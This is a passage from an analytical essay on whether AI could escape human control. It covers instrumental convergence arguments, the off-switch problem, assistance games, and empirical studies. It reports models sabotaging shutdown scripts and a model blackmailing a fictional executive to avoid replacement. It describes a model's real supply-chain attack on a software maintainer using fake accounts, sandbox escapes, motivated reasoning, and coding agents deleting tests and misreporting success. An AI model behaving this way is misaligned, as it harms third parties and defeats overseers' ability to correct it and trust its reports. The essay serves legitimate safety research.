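Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such cases. The systems in them were very simple, and a model trained on most of what people have written is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. He gave the cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best. It listed some sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

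This is a fair objection to the original example, because a system that understands instructions as well as a person does will not follow them as literally as King Midas's wish was granted. But Thorstad tested what a model says about an imaginary case, and a person who can explain why fraud is wrong may still commit it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could understand human values perfectly and not act on them. Experiments in which models have to act are therefore better evidence than their answers about imaginary cases.

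Thorstad also argues that an objective can be wrong without being wrong enough to threaten human control, as with a machine that values green tea slightly too highly. The argument works only if machines care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighs that concern. A fixed objective can easily be that wrong, because whatever its designers leave out gets a weight of zero. In the 2019 debate, Russell compared such omissions to pollution, which a company ignores when nobody charges for it. A language model has no written list that could leave something out, so supporters of the argument need another reason to expect a large error.

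Imitation might be that reason. Russell thinks language models pick up human goals by imitating people. He argues that people act on goals, so the simplest mechanism that could reproduce their behaviour probably contains goals too. If an employee wants a promotion, a helpful machine should want the employee to get it, but a machine that had merely copied the goal would want the promotion for itself.

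But predicting what someone will do doesn't require sharing their aims. A novelist can write a convincing murderer, and a language model learns from speeches by both the prosecution and the defence. To predict both, it has to represent both sides' goals, but it need not adopt either. Later training, based on people's rankings of its answers, may also shape its goals more than imitation did.

If imitation does pass on human goals, it should also pass on human scruples. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. A machine with ordinary human motives would be much less alien than the one in the cancer example. But people behave well partly because others can stop them, and rulers whom nobody could stop have often behaved terribly. A machine with the motives of a fairly decent, ambitious person might not stay decent if it became far more powerful than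 everyone else.

Many language models now work as agents, which brings the standard model back in a different form. A user states an objective in ordinary words, and the system makes a plan and carries it out. The objective may still be incomplete, but the system has learned a great deal about what people usually mean. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case for worrying about AI but says it is unclear whether giving agents the right goals will be hard. That seems a reasonable summary of the evidence on this premise, which is probably the least certain of the five.

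### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, but it can disable its off switch first, which lowers its score by 0.01.

Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables its off switch only because it must stay on to get the coffee, not because it fears death or wants power.

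In the 2019 debate, Russell gave a harsher version, in which the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said that the robot would press it however small the chance of being switched off. That is true only if the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. If p is the chance of shutdown, V the value of the task and c the value lost by disabling the switch, disabling it is worthwhile only when c is less than p × V. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and disabling the switch loses 0.01. With a 0.5 percent chance of shutdown, the robot would leave its switch alone, because it can expect 0.995 by doing so and only 0.99 by disabling it. The more the task is worth, the smaller the chance of shutdown that would give the robot reason to disable the switch. If the task were worth 1,000 and c stayed the same, any chance above one in 100,000 would be enough.

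LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true for one cup, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied for years has a reason to stay on every morning. He also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. A penalty of 1 for disabling the switch would solve the problem above, because disabling it would then be worth −0.01. But the robot might lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch, or hide a fault that would make someone want to use it. A penalty only discourages the actions it covers, and a more capable machine can find more actions that the penalty doesn't cover.

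The neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun's ally in the debate, objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If disabling the switch carried a 20 percent chance that people would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, disabling would be worth only 0.79, and the robot would leave the switch alone. So a machine may have this reason to cooperate with people, but only while they can still defeat it.

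LeCun and Zador had started the debate with an article arguing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. LeCun added that orangutans are intelligent but solitary and don't try to dominate one another. He took this as evidence that instrumental goals (goals useful for reaching other goals) are weak compared with built-in ones. They are right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish for power. But Russell's point was that the coffee robot has no such wish either. And a solitary orangutan has little to gain from ruling others, so Russell's argument doesn't imply that it would try.

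### From coffee to most goals

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had already made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because it can't play chess while it is off and could play better with more computers. It would also protect its goal, because a future version without that goal would play less chess. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers specifically counteract them.

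Bostrom later named the general idea instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have different destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis without doing this, which makes the example look rather dated but shows only that the systems involved did not need the planet or did not pursue the proof above everything else.

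Omohundro relied on examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what could be proved. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. In their main example, the agent can switch itself off permanently, go left or go right. It can remain forever in one state on the left or in either of two on the right. Suppose it wants the highest average reward over an unlimited future, so all that matters is where it ends up.

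If a set of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the states on the right makes going right best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The agent can remain in four states, including off, and if we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, each of the four gets the highest reward equally often. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in at least three-quarters of cases. In the video game Pac-Man, where a surviving player can reach a huge number of states, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

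Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s now. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A state on the right has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two rewards from there, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average.

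The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future and that being off is a single state it can't leave. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, with each counted equally, although designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

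### What the critics leave standing

Thorstad's best criticism is of counting reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but doesn't make him any more likely to be one. In the same way, the number of reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one of them.

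He also shows that the counting is easy to manipulate. Suppose we replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of states we use to describe being out of action doesn't matter. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, and he is surely right to. But then the number of states can't show that machines will avoid shutdown either.

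In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the premise by asking what it would be rational for a superintelligent agent, Sia, to do if her desires were picked at random. In a single decision between two options, she is just as likely to prefer one as the other. He does find three biases: Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk quickly, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

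Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. This seems unrealistic, since an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that his way of assigning probabilities to desires was the place to object, and asked critics what they would use instead. That is a fair question, because anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking has to say how they count goals. The bias he finds in Sia towards having more choices later also matters more than it may seem. An agent that is off has no choices, so in many realistic situations this bias would favour staying on.

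Even his finding that Sia would protect her desires is open to dispute. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a rational machine might let people correct its objective. But a machine that scores its options by their expected coffee output will still give a low score to becoming a machine that makes tea.

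Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, and concludes that power is in some sense a convergent instrumental goal. But often we can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. An army is more useful than a laboratory for some purposes and less useful for others. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it wanted most, whatever that was. So the premise becomes more convincing, and matters more, as machines become more capable.

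Wanting some power is still very different from taking all of it. Thorstad, for example, wants to be paid every month but has no interest in ruling the world. He argues that defenders have to show that many machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that neither arguments like Omohundro's nor the theorems do so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but do not usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in those other countries.

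Most of these objections don't apply to the coffee example, because it doesn't involve counting goals. If shutdown would stop a machine from achieving something it values, the machine has some reason to avoid shutdown, and that reason grows with the value at stake. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values and on what people could do about it. But the claim that most goals lead to dangerous power-seeking remains unproven. The risk to human control therefore depends heavily on whether developers can give machines objectives that include enough concern for that control.

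### Could people get control back?

People correct faulty technology all the time. LeCun said in the 2019 debate that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Russell replied that Facebook proved his point, since it had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both have a point, but Facebook's engineers could change the algorithm because it had no way to stop them, and the premise is about machines that can stop people from changing them.

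An AI system could be harder to overthrow than the many tyrants people have removed from power. Tyrants grow old, quarrel with their heirs and depend on soldiers and taxpayers, whereas an AI system need not age and could keep copies of itself in many countries. If it no longer depended on human labour, a general strike would not weaken it.

LeCun's last resort was a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He thought it would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. That is optimistic, given how many tasks general systems now do better than specialised ones. Even if he is right, people would have to build the second machine before they needed it, give it enough computing power and keep control of it. Without that control, it might defeat the first machine and take its place.

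A loss of control would probably be permanent if the machine was already stronger than everything people could send against it. But people could probably reverse a smaller loss, such as a few AI agents escaping from one company while still depending on computers that people own, even if doing so meant shutting down many useful services.

### Is it the most important problem?

Many researchers take the risk of losing control seriously mainly because the loss could be permanent. People can learn from a disaster they recover from, but they don't get a second try if they lose control permanently. Russell writes that solving the control problem may be, in Bostrom's words, "the essential task of our age". MIRI quotes a statement, signed by many senior researchers, that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also quotes Geoffrey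 Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who once put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent and another time put the existential threat at more than 50 percent. These widely differing estimates show serious concern but don't measure the risk.

The competition that makes AI hard to give up also makes the problem more urgent. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop the race, but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone.

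Other people put present harms first. Russell himself lists surveillance, disinformation, bias, inequality and autonomous weapons among the concerns that AI already raises. These problems have victims now, and people can measure them and test remedies, which is much harder with a machine that doesn't exist yet. Zador called talk of killer robots a distraction from much more serious issues. Thorstad adds that if the case for an AI catastrophe is weaker than its supporters think, then poverty, global health and climate change deserve relatively more attention. This is a good argument about where additional money should go, but a weaker reason to ignore the control problem, since even a small chance of a permanent disaster can justify some research.

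Misuse is another candidate. In the 2019 debate, Yoshua Bengio, another of the most cited AI researchers, worried that one person could unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, and noted that the system would not have to be superintelligent. Solving the control problem would not prevent misuse, because a machine that obeys everyone also obeys criminals. Russell admits that he is not very hopeful about preventing it. Even if researchers knew how to build beneficial machines, someone could remove the safeguards, and the world has done poorly at stopping malicious software.

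A perfect solution might even increase the danger of lasting dictatorship. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some have lost power because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, which obedient machines would not do. Bengio warned about AI concentrating power in the hands of one person or organisation, and such a regime could last as long as its machines did. The people living under it would have lost control as thoroughly as if the machines had taken over, so irreversibility is a reason to worry about obedient machines as well as disobedient ones.

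Which of these two dangers is greater depends on how hard it is to make superintelligent machines obey. A dictator can't rule through such machines unless somebody has worked out how to do this, so if it turns out to be very hard, the machines are the main danger, to dictators as well as everyone else. The more important question is who gives the orders if obedience turns out to be easy to achieve.

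## What present AI systems do when they are restricted or told to stop

The coffee robot disables its off switch because it can't deliver coffee while it is off. Since 2025 researchers have looked for similar behaviour in language models and found some. AI agents have also overstepped their limits on real computer systems. This behaviour could reflect a drive to survive, single-minded pursuit of a task, or confusion about what the system is permitted to do. The difference matters because clearer instructions should fix confusion but might do nothing about a drive to survive.

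### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiments. It gave each model a series of simple questions to answer on a computer. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a message partway through warned that requesting the next question would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

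*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports final results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task, a short quiz. Some did so in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. But the models differed widely, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, which the experiments support, from the claim that future systems would resist when continuing would lead to catastrophe. Results from a short quiz provide little evidence about the second claim.

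Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When the team told the model that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

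Palisade had also tested stronger wording in its 2025 post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. One version told models that they must allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and another added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. Ambiguity therefore explains Gemini's behaviour well, but it is a poor explanation for a model that keeps working after being told to allow the shutdown even if its task is unfinished.

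Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it appeared in the "system prompt", where developers put their standing instructions. Models are supposed to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message, and none of the three readings predicts this result. If the position of an instruction matters this much, a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the rate with another.

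Most of the evidence still comes from Palisade, and there has been little independent replication. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an attempt to rebuild Palisade's set-up from end to end, but this was a one-week project with a deliberately modest aim.

A different set of tests gives more support to the idea of a survival drive. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model turned to blackmail and other insider misconduct in as many as 96 percent of the tested scenarios. In one run, it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Triggers included the prospect of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goals. The testers had planted the secret in the emails, so the rate applies to a situation built to tempt the model. Anthropic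 has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though newer case studies include agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

### The July 2026 incident

A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. The institute had been testing models with a common hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

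Anthropic's Mythos 5 had looked for a way in through the real internet. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This is called a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches victims through software they trust. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

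Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs the institute examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs.

Several facts about the exercise make confusion a more likely explanation. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that UK AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. In August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Cyber Daily adds that a configuration error had left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. Mythos 5 had also called the people it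 was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

### Telling the model that its target is real

If Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken a real person for a character, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for UK AISI. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record of the work with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

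The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. Once it had received about four clarifications, it usually said, when the researchers questioned it separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its actions did not change to match.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have given this order less weight than a normal instruction, because people would usually put it in the system prompt or the user's message. Even so, the order worked much better than the sixteen facts about the victim, which had not stopped any attacks.

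Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked separately whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and what they did when they resumed the task. The researchers counted a model as continuing if it either prepared or attempted an attack. On that broad measure, ten models continued in 42 percent of 2,250 runs.

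Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers keep such files. It also treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

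### How common the behaviour is

The same team tested whether the July event was unusual by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly specified target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the main reason models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
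|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
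| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column shows that the models with zeros held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 did so mostly because the attack was out of bounds. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because it ran out of space before finishing 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

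These were all hacking exercises, in which a model is told to break into systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case from other work in which Claude overstepped on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than its earlier hacking incidents. It presents them as examples, so they show that the behaviour occurs outside hacking exercises but not how often.

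In those four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as severe. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to get a closer look, and far fewer can have given a model a reason to attack anyone.

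*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary use. Of 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. This didn't threaten anyone's control over anything important, but the user received a false report about work they might not have checked.

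### Survival, the task or a misunderstanding

A drive to survive explains the least of this behavior. Nobody threatened to shut Mythos 5 down in July, and if it had given up, it would only have failed the exercise. In Palisade's experiments, the models that resisted always had questions left to answer, so they could have been resisting either to finish the task or to stay on. DeepMind's result helps distinguish these motives, because Gemini stopped resisting when a sentence specified which instruction took priority. That sentence should not have been enough if Gemini had been resisting in order to survive.

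The blackmail tests are the best evidence that models resist shutdown for reasons other than finishing a task, because the prospect of replacement could trigger blackmail. But a model with a job in a simulated company also loses the chance to do that job when the company replaces it. A cleaner test would threaten a model with shutdown after it had finished all its work, so that an unfinished task could not explain any resistance.

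Confusion explains more of the behaviour. It fits Gemini's case, and it was surely part of the four incidents in which Claude had received false information about where it was. It fits Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays much less well. By then the model had the facts, and when asked, it could say that a real person would suffer and that the attack was outside the exercise, but it did not use this knowledge while working on the task. That is more worrying than ignorance, because people usually test whether a system understands a rule by asking about it.

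Most of the findings are consistent with a model single-mindedly trying to finish its task. The July exercise had no apparent solution, the bad arguments all favoured carrying on, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped in the later simulations when something blocked its way. Anthropic reached a similar view of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reasoning their way to whatever conclusion let them finish, but they had no access to the details of that training.

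Ruling out a survival drive would not rule out the danger Russell and Omohundro describe, since the coffee robot has no such drive either. But ordinary words can change a model's objective, which counts against a simple version of their argument. One sentence made Gemini accept shutdown, and a prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks. A robot that cared only about coffee would have ignored both. Still, stopping most attacks is not enough if one failure could be permanent, and somebody has to think of the prohibition beforehand. UK AISI, for example, did not think it needed to tell a model with alignment training to leave strangers alone.

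### What falling rates show

Anthropic's later models do much better on these tests. In November 2026 the company tested how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but the fall from 39 percent is large, as is the fall in UK AISI's simulations from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1.

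These figures show that a developer can greatly reduce a known kind of misbehaviour on a known kind of test within months, and that rates need not rise as models become more capable. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where the rate of attempted delivery rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Greater skill may be part of the reason, because a model held back only by obstacles will attack more often once it can overcome them.

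It is also uncertain how well the tests predict real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests someone built. Newer Claude models more often suspect that they are being tested, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for doing little to estimate how this changes their behaviour. Tests could either overstate or understate how safely models behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six behaved better in real use.

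Even an accurate low rate can add up. If an agent uses something outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of opportunities, and each opportunity is independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 opportunities is about 96 percent. Opportunities should be rarer in real use than in a sandbox that testers weakened on purpose, but companies run these agents millions of times. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model never attacks, since a model that attacks in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent runs without attacking.

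The rates are least informative about machines that people could not stop. In July the attack failed and UK AISI's staff noticed the data transfers, so nobody lost control on the definition used here. People could also shut down, retrain or replace all the models in these studies. A more capable machine might behave well only while people could do that, and researchers cannot observe what it would do once they couldn't by testing a machine that people can still defeat.

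## Assistance games: machines that must learn what people want

Since tests can't settle how a machine would behave once people could no longer stop it, Russell starts with its design. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives his answer as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
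3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover whole futures as well as single wishes. Someone who asks for coffee also prefers a future in which the kitchen doesn't burn down, though she wouldn't think to mention it. He uses "behaviour" just as broadly, to include commands, choices, permissions, doing nothing, and even the objects and institutions people have made. If King Midas's magic had followed these principles, his wish would have counted as evidence that he valued gold, and every meal he had ever eaten as evidence that he valued food.

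The word "only" in the first principle also matters, because it means that Russell's machine has no interests of its own. Economists study how employers can get good work out of employees, who do have their own interests, but nobody needs to pay or threaten Russell's machine.

### Why uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn

Suppose a household robot is choosing what to cook. It knows that its owner values pasta at 6, and it thinks she is equally likely to value curry at 10 or at 0. Curry is worth 5 on average, so if the robot can't find out more, it cooks pasta. A robot that was certain she valued curry at 5 would do the same. When a machine has no way to learn more, it can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave no differently.

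Now suppose the robot can ask, and that interrupting her costs 0.5. Half the time she will say she loves curry, and otherwise it will cook pasta:

Ask first: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 7.5
Cook pasta without asking: 6

The robot asks because it is uncertain; if it were certain, it would expect to learn nothing by asking. This is why Russell says his model differs from the standard one mainly in that the machine keeps receiving information about preferences from people while it runs.

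The same idea changes how a machine interprets praise and criticism. A machine whose objective is to collect approval has a reason to seize the approval button and press it itself, which researchers call wireheading. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell's slides for a talk, treats a reward signal as a human action that provides information about what the person wants. A machine would gain nothing by pressing the button itself, because it would learn nothing about the person.

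### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. They define it by listing its parts:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot.
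- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have, and θ is one of them.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive when they take actions a_H and a_R in state s.
- P₀ is the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count.

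Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot uses the human's actions to update its beliefs about θ. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Because they share the reward, the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the definition requires neither.

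An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, gives the machine a more passive role. The machine watches a person act, assumes that she is doing well by her own standards, and infers those standards. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her standards as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Assistance games avoid this because the robot's objective is always to increase the human's reward.

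Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a person who works efficiently is often a poor teacher. Someone who quickly makes herself a good cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. To teach the robot, she has to do things she wouldn't bother to do if she were alone.

### Paperclips and staples

Their office-supplies example illustrates this with numbers. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She knows θ, but the robot at first treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She makes two items of her choice, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

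The robot can't learn anything more after its turn, so it does best by acting as if θ were equal to its average estimate, m:

90 paperclips: 90m
50 of each: 50m + 50(1 − m) = 50
90 staples: 90(1 − m)

It therefore makes paperclips if m is above 5/9, or about 0.556, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the human ignores the robot. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), so she makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. If the robot expects this and sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average, 0.75, as its estimate, and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

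Once the human knows how the robot will respond, she should count what it makes as well as what she makes:

Two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
One of each: 1 + 50 = 51
Two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

Two paperclips are now best only if θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554), and two staples only if θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). In between, she makes one of each. The robot still has no reason to change its responses, because its average estimates of θ are now about 0.78 after two paperclips, 0.5 after one of each and 0.22 after two staples.

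Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, considers the case θ = 0.49, with values in dollars. On her own turn, the human could make two staples worth $1.02, but she makes one of each, worth $1.00. By giving up two cents, she teaches the robot that she values the two items almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples, which raises the total from $46.92 to $51.00.

However, teaching adds much less on average than it does here. Across all values of θ, the players' expected total is 51.50 if the robot learns nothing from her choice, 69.00 if it watches her act as if she were alone, and 69.27 if she teaches it. The total would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Watching therefore provides almost all the benefit in this game, and teaching adds nearly all of the small remainder.

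### When watching is not enough

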